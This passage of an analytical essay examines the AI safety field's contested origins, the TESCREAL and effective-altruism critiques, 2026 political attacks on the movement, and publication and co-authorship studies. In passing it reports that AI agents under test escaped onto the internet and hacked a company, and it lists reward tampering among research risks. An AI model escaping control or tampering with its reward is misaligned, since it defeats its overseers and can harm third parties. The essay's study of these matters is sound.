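benefit = k × ln(N)

Under this assumption, every doubling of the field adds the same benefit, and one more researcher in a field of N is worth about k/N, where k is the importance of the problem. If the 1,100 insiders are the whole field, one more is worth k/1,100. If the field also includes a hypothetical 10,000 academics in neighbouring areas, each counted as a tenth of a specialist, it is equivalent to 2,100 specialists, and one more specialist is worth k/2,100, about 48% less.

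| Weight given to each of the 10,000 academics (invented) | Effective size of the field | Value of one more specialist | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,100 | k/1,100 | None |
| 2% | 1,300 | k/1,300 | 15% |
| 10% | 2,100 | k/2,100 | 48% |
| 20% | 3,100 | k/3,100 | 65% |

People familiar with the subject disagree across the range the table covers. One commenter on Leech's post could imagine that working on a relevant topic without existential risk in mind made the work only 10% less useful, but would not have been too surprised if the figure were 98%.

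A founding story can influence which row somebody picks. Someone who believes alignment began with Yudkowsky and grew through MIRI and people close to it will probably look for researchers in that network and give academics little or no weight. Someone who traces it to Wiener and to machine learning research on safe exploration will find thousands of people with some connection to the problem. The weight is supposed to measure how useful these researchers' work is today, which neither history settles.

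Accurate histories can mislead in another way, because a problem that was once neglected may be less neglected now. MIRI's early staff did have few colleagues, but if one more person was worth k/100 when the field had 100 people, one more is worth an eleventh of that when it has 1,100. Someone could argue that k, which reflects the problem's importance, has grown as powerful AI has come closer, perhaps by more than elevenfold. The small number of people who first worked on the problem is not evidence for or against that growth.

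## Scholarly criticism based on the field's origins

FTX's spending on AI safety in 2022 also drew attention from people who study how researchers form their beliefs. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed had often met effective altruists at AI events and considered them a close group that was not necessarily mainstream. She told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune seemed likely to boost the group. Some computer science professors, for instance, used FTX grants to buy themselves out of a term's teaching without asking what the fund was trying to achieve.

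Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton published their study as *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They asked how people in AI safety develop and maintain a community through their social, intellectual and organisational practices. They called it an "epistemic community", meaning one whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge, and they studied four of its activities:

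- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) and students of existential risk had merged into a single community, and that its recruiting and research supported each other. For example, a student might join a university club, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, find the community's forums and decide to work on AI risk. After taking a job building language models, the student might spend evenings on the same forums reading papers about making such models safer. Ahmed and colleagues also found that members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which kept their ideas in circulation despite public criticism.

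The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. Most sciences also have career advisers, favourite books and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, including AI ethics, which studies existing harms of AI such as bias. They also describe how beliefs spread without testing whether those beliefs are true. Ahmed and some of the same colleagues examined the daily work of alignment researchers in a separate project, according to Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP).

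When a philosopher asked whether people in AI safety disclose their funding and ties, as researchers paid by the tobacco industry have to, Ahmed answered that they tend to do the opposite. Ahmed and others had seen forum posts suggesting that people leave out or play down a project's connection to effective altruism. Ahmed did not say how common this was. It would be worth finding out, because if it is common, outsiders will wrongly count some people as independent.

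### A claimed descent from eugenics

Ahmed's paper appeared in a 2024 special issue of First Monday, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, alongside a much more hostile history by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Gebru and Torres argued that much of the motivation for trying to build AGI comes from ideas rooted in British and American eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They named seven connected ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

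As Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres used writings by leading figures, investigative journalism about money and organisations, and existing histories of eugenics. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, had already described most of the descent for the magazine Truthdig. Together, the two accounts run as follows:

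1. Francis Galton and later eugenicists, writing after Darwin, wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer.
2. Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, was also an early transhumanist. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits.
3. In the 1990s, genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within one generation. Gebru and Torres call this the second wave of eugenics and include transhumanism in it.
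4. The first organised transhumanists called themselves Extropians, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both in their circle. Singularitarians expected self-improving machines to transform the world, while cosmists hoped to merge with technology and spread through space.
5. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, and the rationalist community grew out of it.
6. Effective altruism, in Torres's view, is what happens when rationalists turn to ethics.
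7. In the early 2010s, some effective altruists worked out how many people might live in the far future and became longtermists. Safe AGI would make that future much more likely, so they "pioneered the field of 'AI safety'".

The fourth step is well supported. The sixth is doubtful, because many early effective altruists worked on malaria nets and deworming. The dates in the last step are wrong, since Yudkowsky's institute had turned to the dangers of AI by 2003 and Bostrom was publishing on existential risk by 2002. Correcting them shortens the path from the Extropians to AI safety, which helps Gebru and Torres's case, but it also means effective altruism and longtermism can't have started the field.

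Besides tracing the seven groups' intellectual ancestry, Gebru and Torres argue that the groups share members, hopes of utopia, fears of apocalypse and a preoccupation with IQ. Torres also quotes a passage in which Bostrom discussed, as an existential risk, the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". This is better evidence than Huxley's career because it comes from a founder of the field, but one passage can't show how widely others in AI safety share the view. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working on AGI reject these ideologies or don't know how close they are to them.

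Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, went further, telling Hendrix that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now. That is hard to believe, because Turing and Good had both written about machines cleverer than people by the mid-1960s, decades before transhumanists organised. It is more plausible that the ideologies brought AGI companies into existence sooner.

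Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on their account of the field's history. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a definite job, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore urge researchers to build systems with a limited purpose.

### How later writers use the two papers

Later writers often cite the two papers together. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) cite both for the criticism that ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism made AI safety ideologically uniform and shut out people outside the group. Their own research was about why people who study AI's risks so rarely run studies with human participants. They surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17, and found reasons that included unfamiliar methods, doubts about validity, and shortages of time and money.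 These obstacles could make a field narrow even without any ties to effective altruism.

Wang uses Ahmed's account of the community but begins the history of existential risk with Wiener's 1960 essay. Wiener does not appear in Torres's seven steps, so a writer can accept Ahmed's description of today's community without accepting Torres's account of its origins.

Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that AI safety overlooks anti-Blackness, or racism specifically against Black people, because of the field's intellectual roots. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as representing all of humanity. In their view, AI safety researchers do something similar when they decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as merely bias.

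Silva and Oduro then tested part of this on 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, using language models to classify the papers from their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro had also stated which results would count against their expectations, which few other writers on either side of this argument have done.

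Their definitions explain part of the result. Each paper could belong to only one field, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racism would rarely count as safety. This doesn't explain why so few safety papers mentioned race even in passing, but the counts can't show that eugenics is the reason. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on race, 55% of them at three ethics conferences. The other 114 or so were among the 67,582 papers at the machine learning and language conferences, or roughly one in 600. Race is a rare subject throughout machine learning, and most papers at those conferences have nothing to do with AI safety.

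### The genetic fallacy

In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its source. The blogger writes that, by Torres's reasoning, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be a eugenicist too. The post instead traces effective altruism to the philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer. It also objects that critics can discredit almost anything by grouping it with something worse. For example, a critic of democracy could invent an ideology called "Demotism" that includes democracy, fascism and communism, then blame democrats for deaths under the other two.

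The seven groups also disagree with one another. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders see what some people on opposing sides have in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think AI will largely determine the future and that descendants of humanity should spread to the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise share assumptions about voting and free speech that would be unfamiliar to a medieval peasant. Brennan objects that Torres treats such shared assumptions as one creed, even though an effective altruist may worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

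Some critics accept parts of the case. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* concedes many of Torres's earlier criticisms of Bostrom, but holds that newer versions of longtermism, especially Ord's, avoid them. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh share some of the objections to the TESCREAL philosophies, but reply that Gebru and Torres ignore the progressive wing of each. They argued against the acronym again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

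*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, which is a parody or close to one, traces the critics' own ideas to Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism and gives them an even longer acronym, R9PRESENTATIONALISM. Commenters asked whether it was satire, and one asked how to check the history. The writer defended the piece and promised sources later. A determined historian who can draw on four centuries can probably find disreputable origins for any view.

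Whether Gebru and Torres commit the fallacy depends on the question they are asking. DAIR, Gebru's institute, presents their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an inquiry into what motivates people to build AGI, and the history of an idea is relevant to why people hold it. They would commit the fallacy if they concluded that AI can't escape human control because some of the first people to worry about it had objectionable views. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports a similar reply, that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who developed the idea believed. Politicians and campaigners who repeat the story are usually less careful to distinguish why people hold an idea from whether it is true.

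### When origins are evidence

Someone who can't assess the arguments about AI risk may reasonably ask how many informed people accept them. It then matters how those people formed their opinions, because their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems in at least three ways.

The first criticism concerns selection for people who already believe that AI poses an existential risk. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with experts about the field and acknowledges that all of them already took this risk seriously, at least to some extent. Their agreement that the risk is serious is therefore not evidence that it is.

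People may also depend on the same funder. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists some of the projects the organisation has funded, including 80,000 Hours, the training programmes MATS and BlueDot Impact, and many university groups. A student could go through several of these, all funded by the same organisation. People who doubt the risk are less likely to receive a grant to work on it, though this doesn't mean that anybody is insincere.

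Finally, they may have learned from the same texts, as Ahmed's invented student did. According to Transformer, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. If an influential book contains a mistake, its readers may all repeat it.

A formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose n people each give an opinion, all equally reliable, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. If ρ is 0, one person's mistake tells us nothing about anyone else's, and if it is 1, they all make the same mistake. The average of their opinions is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

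n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 people and ρ = 0.5, this is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody has measured ρ for AI safety.

| ρ | 20 opinions count as | 200 opinions count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation between people's errors (ρ) is 0.5, recruiting another 180 people from the same background adds almost nothing, while one person whose errors are independent of the group's adds the equivalent of a full independent opinion. The professors who told Krueger around 2022 that they had begun to fear extinction may therefore be better evidence than a much larger number of new forum members. This depends on whether the professors reached that view independently. If Ahmed and colleagues are right about how far the community's members and ideas have spread, some of the professors may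 not have.

Agreement alone isn't enough to estimate ρ. Astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse because they can all calculate it, so it would be a mistake to count them as one astronomer. A high ρ also doesn't make a belief false. It means that the number of people who hold the belief is weaker evidence for it, but an argument or experiment that outsiders can check for themselves is still just as strong.

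The same test applies to the critics. Ahmed's paper and Gebru and Torres's appeared in the same special issue, whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers on power in AI that were having trouble finding a publisher, and that they wanted the reviews to be supportive. Reviewers elsewhere had complained that some of the papers were too negative or generalised too much about people. Metcalf thought those reviewers were protecting their own community from criticism. He may be right, but sympathetic reviewers are also more likely to share an author's mistakes. If the errors in the two papers have a correlation of 0.5, again an invented figure, citing both is equivalent to citing 1.3 independent sources.

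Torres has since restated the argument in a reference work entry called *TESCREAL*, so the entry is not an independent third source. Silva and Oduro took their history from the same two papers, so they add little support for it. Their figures on race are more independent, because anyone can check them against the conference abstracts.

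## Political use of the field's origins, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, reporters in Washington started asking who was paying for advice on AI. Bordelon (2023), in *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult*, wrote in Politico that the movement's billionaires were spending heavily in the capital and influencing how the White House and Congress approached regulation. The article, which another site reposted as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, included a short founding story in which a rationalist approach to human suffering had turned, in some observers' view, into a cult obsessed with an AI doomsday. It also discussed donors linked to the movement who paid for fellows to work in government offices, a subject the Washington Examiner took up again in November 2025. Voters have good reason to want to know who pays the people advising their representatives, whether or not AI is dangerous.

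David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the same facts to argue that the danger was invented. He wrote on X in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion of their money to a few effective altruist donors. As evidence that the money had shaped public opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show what effect the donors' spending had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating,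 bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise.

Early in 2026, critics used the label to attack Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, a partisan commentary, presented the refusal as effective altruists trying to impose their morality on the government. One of Anthropic's stated reasons was that AI is not yet reliable enough to operate weapons alone, and Dario Amodei's connections don't affect whether that is true.

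Even Trump's supporters could fall under suspicion. In May, more than 60 of them, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the Humans First campaign asking Trump to require government approval of the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced the campaign's origins to effective altruists and quoted a claim that the movement hired Republicans "to provide them cover". By this reasoning, Democratic support shows that the cause is partisan and Republican support shows that it is in disguise, so no pattern of support could count against the theory.

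### From a resignation to a memo

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company. Peter Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* starts its account of the quarrel with this incident.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and left two months before his equity was due to vest. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. On 11 or 12 September (accounts differ) Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman and other heads of AI companies supported him.

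Coxon's opponents began to look into his past and found much of what they wanted in a Wall Street Journal profile, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and after leaving Cambridge in 2020 he joined a group of London rationalists who hoped to remake British government. But he was not a major figure among AI safety advocates, and a friend who warned that pretraining might endanger the world had failed to talk him out of it. Coxon told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people quickly spread his statements, and some of the groups involved have funders connected to effective altruism. His background and the help he received with publicity are well established, but the only evidence about who made the decision to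 leave is his own word.

On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. In the same week the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported these remarks for Axios, along with Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", which was at least ten months old. By 17 September, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, had described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

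A memo then began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and published parts of it on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. Its writer claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", and named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network. The writer was a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House, though some news reports have called the document a White House memo.

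The memo also misidentified the movement's founders. An AFP history in The Standard names Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who started GiveWell in 2007, and William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who started the pledge organisation Giving What We Can in 2009. Amodei may have been an early supporter, but he founded neither organisation. Calling him a founder helped Trump's allies by giving them one person to attack for his company, the movement and fears about AI. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's surrogates saw him as an easy foil.

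Another ally, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

### Two maps of a network

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claimed to have found a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. Its case is mostly biographical. For each organisation involved in the summer's events, the Review listed who had funded it, which of its staff had accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and whom they had worked with, lived with or married. It then linked these people to a timeline of events: an open letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies on 28 July, a report on the OpenAI hacking incident by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research on 26 August, and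 Coxon's resignation.

Some of these links are weaker than the Review suggests. It says Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, but he was one of five co-founders, along with the physicist Max Tegmark. An account on the forum is weak evidence of a tie to the movement, since anyone can register and critics of the movement argue there too. The same method would tie the Review itself to the origins of AI alignment, because Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper in 1987 and later became one of the Singularity Institute's best-known supporters.

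The blogger DataRepublican also mapped the network, and introduced the map with a philosophical argument against effective altruism. According to DataRepublican, effective altruists multiply the probability of each outcome by its value and treat extinction as infinitely bad, so they need only show that its probability isn't zero. DataRepublican objected that nobody can calculate the value of the future, and that the same people would be just as frightened of something else if AI did not exist.

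That misdescribes the people it is about. Karnofsky rejected the appeal to tiny probabilities in 2012, when supporters of the Singularity Institute used it to ask for money. The researchers who spoke after Coxon's resignation did not rely on tiny probabilities either. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, and Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. These figures may be far too high, but answering them requires an argument about AI. DataRepublican's doubts about prediction are also hard to reconcile with the confident claim, in the same post, that the catastrophes people foresee will never arrive.

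### From a shared origin to a false alarm

Sacks and the makers of these maps both start from the claim that the people warning about AI come from one movement and depend on the same few donors. The full argument is roughly that their warnings are therefore a coordinated campaign, and so the alarm is false.

Much of the first claim is true. Effective altruists supply a large share of the money for AI safety, and many of the people on the maps know each other well. But shared donors are to be expected in a field this small. Suppose half of all AI safety organisations had received money from the same donor (an invented figure). If five organisations chosen at random were involved in some event, at least two would share that donor 81% of the time. Finding the connection is therefore weak evidence of a plot, because it would probably also be there if a small field were just reacting to the news.

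The evidence that the publicity was planned is stronger. The Review reports that the Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, from an account less than a week old, and that a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo were among those who reposted him within 15 minutes. This looks arranged, and it fits Coxon's own statement that he had asked people in AI safety for advice. But campaigners of every kind arrange interviews in advance. To show that someone premeditated the whole sequence, the Review would need something like a plan from before July or instructions from a donor, and it has neither. Some participants also acted against the supposed plan. Elon Musk joined the calls for a slowdown but helped stall a proposal for an industry-funded regulator, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump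 on AI*, another republished Journal report.

Even a proven campaign would not show that the alarm is false. People who sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone will organise whether they are right or wrong. How much their organising should change anyone's mind depends on a ratio:

odds of danger afterwards = odds beforehand × P(campaign if the danger is real) / P(campaign if it is not)

Someone who puts the danger at 10%, and thinks a campaign would be 90% likely if the danger were real and 80% likely if it were not, should raise their estimate to about 11% on learning of the campaign. They should lower it only if campaigns were more likely when there was no danger, for instance because the campaigners profit from false alarms. Coordination does make the number of campaigners weaker evidence. The Stanford Review stopped short of dismissing the danger, conceding that the slowdown its targets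 wanted might well reduce existential risk, whereas Trump called the whole thing a hoax.

Supporters of faster AI development run campaigns too. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked several covert accounts to a super PAC, a political fund that can spend without limit. One account, "Doomers are dumb", began posting relentlessly about AI in October, around the time an affiliated group started campaigning. It argued with "Jonathan Doomer", a self-described AI sceptic who had started posting about AI the same day. Evidence of coordination does not refute the arguments of either side.

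The Economist complained that opponents of AI doomerism "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball", in a leader that the Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It was impressed that effective altruists had repeatedly predicted AI's rapid progress, but warned that they reach some odd conclusions.

### Whether the fear is marketing

People who call the campaign a false alarm often say that AI companies spread the fear themselves, either to make their products seem powerful or to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The usual reply is that the fear is older than the companies. AFP's history in The Standard notes that Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and Musk and others started OpenAI only in 2015. Singer traces the fear to Turing in the 1950s.

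This reply refutes the claim that the companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that they make no use of it now, since a fear they didn't invent can still help sell their products. The fear also played a part in the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, which effective altruists helped start in the belief that people who understood the dangers should control the technology. What the companies do today is better evidence. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, points out that they discourage their employees from discussing existential risk in public, which would make little sense if they were using that risk as marketing. A company might still want only its chief executive to deliver the message, but that would not explain why Coxon, who had equity to lose, resigned to deliver a harsher one.

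Anyone who uses this defence also has to choose a forerunner to cite. Yudkowsky's warnings came before the companies, but citing them confirms the link to the rationalists that critics are attacking. Citing Turing avoids this problem because he died half a century before the rationalist and effective altruist movements began. It also undermines the memo's claim that effective altruists created the fear of AI, though they may well have built most of the organisations that now promote it.

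### Anthropic keeps its distance

MIRI claims to have founded AI alignment because that gives its opinions more weight. For Anthropic's leaders, a connection to the field's origins was a problem in 2026. Dario Amodei has insisted that he is not an effective altruist, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology."

The personal connections are undisputed. Karnofsky was once Dario Amodei's roommate, is married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic, and Sam Bankman-Fried was an early investor in the company. Dario Amodei was also one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy in 2016. A person can have these connections and still reject a movement's beliefs. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the attacks came, which gave its leaders a strong reason to avoid the label, so their denials are weak evidence about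 where their ideas came from.

Effective altruists were more willing to accept the connection. AFP interviewed several around a mid-October conference in New York for *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), which Khaleej Times published on 9 November. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought people misunderstood the movement partly because its ideas were strange, and he saw the attention as a chance to explain them. He said it was false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health had received much more of the money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

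Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the conference, said that "without those pioneers" nobody would take AI safety very seriously even now. Brandes had once found the movement's interest in AI off-putting, so his praise is not simply loyalty. But his claim is probably too strong. Wiener and Turing had warned about the dangers long before, and David Krueger remembers that useful language models did more than the early arguments to make alignment respectable among his colleagues. The pioneers more plausibly brought serious work forward by some years.

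Singer's other reply was a newsletter essay, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026). He cited a finding by The Economist that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it. That is some reassurance for the movement, though people who choose to learn about it are probably more sympathetic than average.

### Critics on the left

Trump's opponents criticized effective altruism too, rather than defending it against his attacks. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, argued in The Nation that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump complained about. In October, a New Republic writer argued at greater length that effective altruism, especially its longtermist branch, gives very rich people moral permission to gather wealth and power, because they can always claim that the returns will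 do more good later. The writer used Bankman-Fried as the main example and presented Yudkowsky as a figurehead who sees himself as a messiah.

This is nearly the reverse of the White House memo. Trump's allies accuse the movement of trying to cripple the AI industry, while the New Republic's writer blames the movement for helping technology billionaires act without restraint. Both can draw support from the same history, because people worried about AI gave money and staff to the companies now building it. The Defense Department's post, which the New Republic's writer called "seemingly unprompted", came within a week of Coxon's resignation and days after Amodei's essay. Like Gebru and Torres, the writer was more interested in who holds power over AI than in whether it might escape human control.

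A writer at Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, handled the inference more carefully. The writer admitted to having little background in AI, called popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (ERL) a mix of absurd ideas, and was troubled that so many people warning about AI believed them. But the writer added that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine". In a later post, the writer observed that people from these movements are everywhere, both among those building AI and among those raising the alarm. If so, a shared origin can't explain why someone is alarmed, because it is just as common among people who kept building AI.

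### Effects on opinion, law and money

Nobody has measured how the attacks on effective altruism affected public opinion. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, noted that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The pollster David Shor, quoted by Zvi, found that 64% thought AI could threaten human survival. Public attention to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. The hacking incident and Coxon's resignation could explain all of this, and the attacks might have slowed the rise.

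Shor also found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action, even after pollsters reminded them of the risk from China. None of these polls tested the founding story in the same way, for example by telling a random half of respondents that effective altruists had funded the field and comparing their answers with the other half's.

There is no measured effect on law either. The Journal attributes White House policy decisions mostly to personal access. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute call to scrap an order for extended government review of AI models. Trump signed a weaker version after pressure from Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who feared cyberattacks on banks. Members of Congress consulted MIRI, one of the organisations that the attacks were meant to discredit. After Coxon's resignation, Nate Soares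 of MIRI went to a meeting planned with one representative and found about six, who wanted to know how much time was left and what to do.

No published figures connect the attacks to any change in grants for AI safety. Robinson told AFP that effective altruism was "on an up", and pointed to attendance at the New York conference. But the movement had been recovering from the collapse of FTX, so attendance might have risen even without the attacks.

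## Publication counts and co-authorship data

Researchers have measured AI safety's papers much more closely than its politics. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a count of papers to challenge the idea that the field is mainly about existential risk. They argued that safety research continues older work on making technologies such as aircraft and nuclear plants safe. Their argument amounts to another account of the field's founding, in which engineers come before philosophers and forum writers.

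On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also required a word connected with some stage of a system's life, but this excluded little, since "model", "data" and "system" all qualified. The search produced 2,666 papers. Another 117 came from tracing the literature outwards from 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear reason for wanting safe algorithms, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, which they sorted by the risks they addressed. From most to least common, these were:

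- noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data
- lack of monitoring, when people can't see what a model is doing
- system misspecification, when designers misunderstand what a system is for
- lack of control enforcement, including agents whose goals differ from people's preferences
- unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error
- adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool a model
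- non-stationary distributions, when conditions change over time
- undesirable behaviour, such as a machine tampering with its own reward

The few papers that discussed existential risk directly were in the last and smallest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worried that defining the field by that risk would exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt the risk against safety measures in general. They did not want research on existential risk to stop.

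### How the search terms shape the field

The word "robust" probably explains much of this result. Machine learning researchers call a method robust if it still works well with bad data, so a search for "robust" will find many papers on noise and outliers, whatever their writers think about AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found four clusters of terms in the abstracts, one of which covered classification methods such as support vector machines and random forests. A search for "corrigibility" or "superintelligence" would have produced a different list. They do not report repeating the count without "robust", which would have shown how much the word affected the result.

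An earlier survey, *AI safety* (2020), used different categories and covered an even broader field. It included AI ethics among the field's fast-growing parts, while value alignment was one of its smaller topics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the databases also leave out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, so their count can't be used to measure what share of all safety research is about existential risk. It does show that many people publish peer-reviewed safety research without mentioning that risk.

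A paper on robust classifiers may resemble reliability engineering even if its writer has never read any work in that field. To show that AI safety has roots in the older engineering literature, someone would have to trace citations back to it from AI safety papers.

Roytburg and Miller, who trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, chose very different search terms. Their safety keywords, which include "corrigibility", "power-seeking", "instrumental goals" and "existential risk", came from surveys organised around the five problems in "Concrete Problems". In both studies, the search terms were more likely to find papers that fit the history the researchers then told.

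### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how often people in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at four machine learning conferences, five language processing conferences and three conferences on safety or ethics. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check the 11,831 papers that matched, and it kept 6,442. On a sample of 120 decisions, it agreed with one human annotator 109 times and with the other 113 times.

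They then scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. The score partly measures vocabulary. "Explainability" was a safety term and "algorithmic audit" an ethics term, so two people studying the same opaque model could be placed in different fields.

The main result is about homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, each author is a point and a link joins two people who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. If SS is the number of links between two safety authors, EE the number between two ethics authors, and SE the number between one of each, then

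homophily = (SS + EE) / (SS + EE + SE)

Of the co-authorship links, 83.1% were within a single field, so roughly one in six connected a safety author with an ethics author. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

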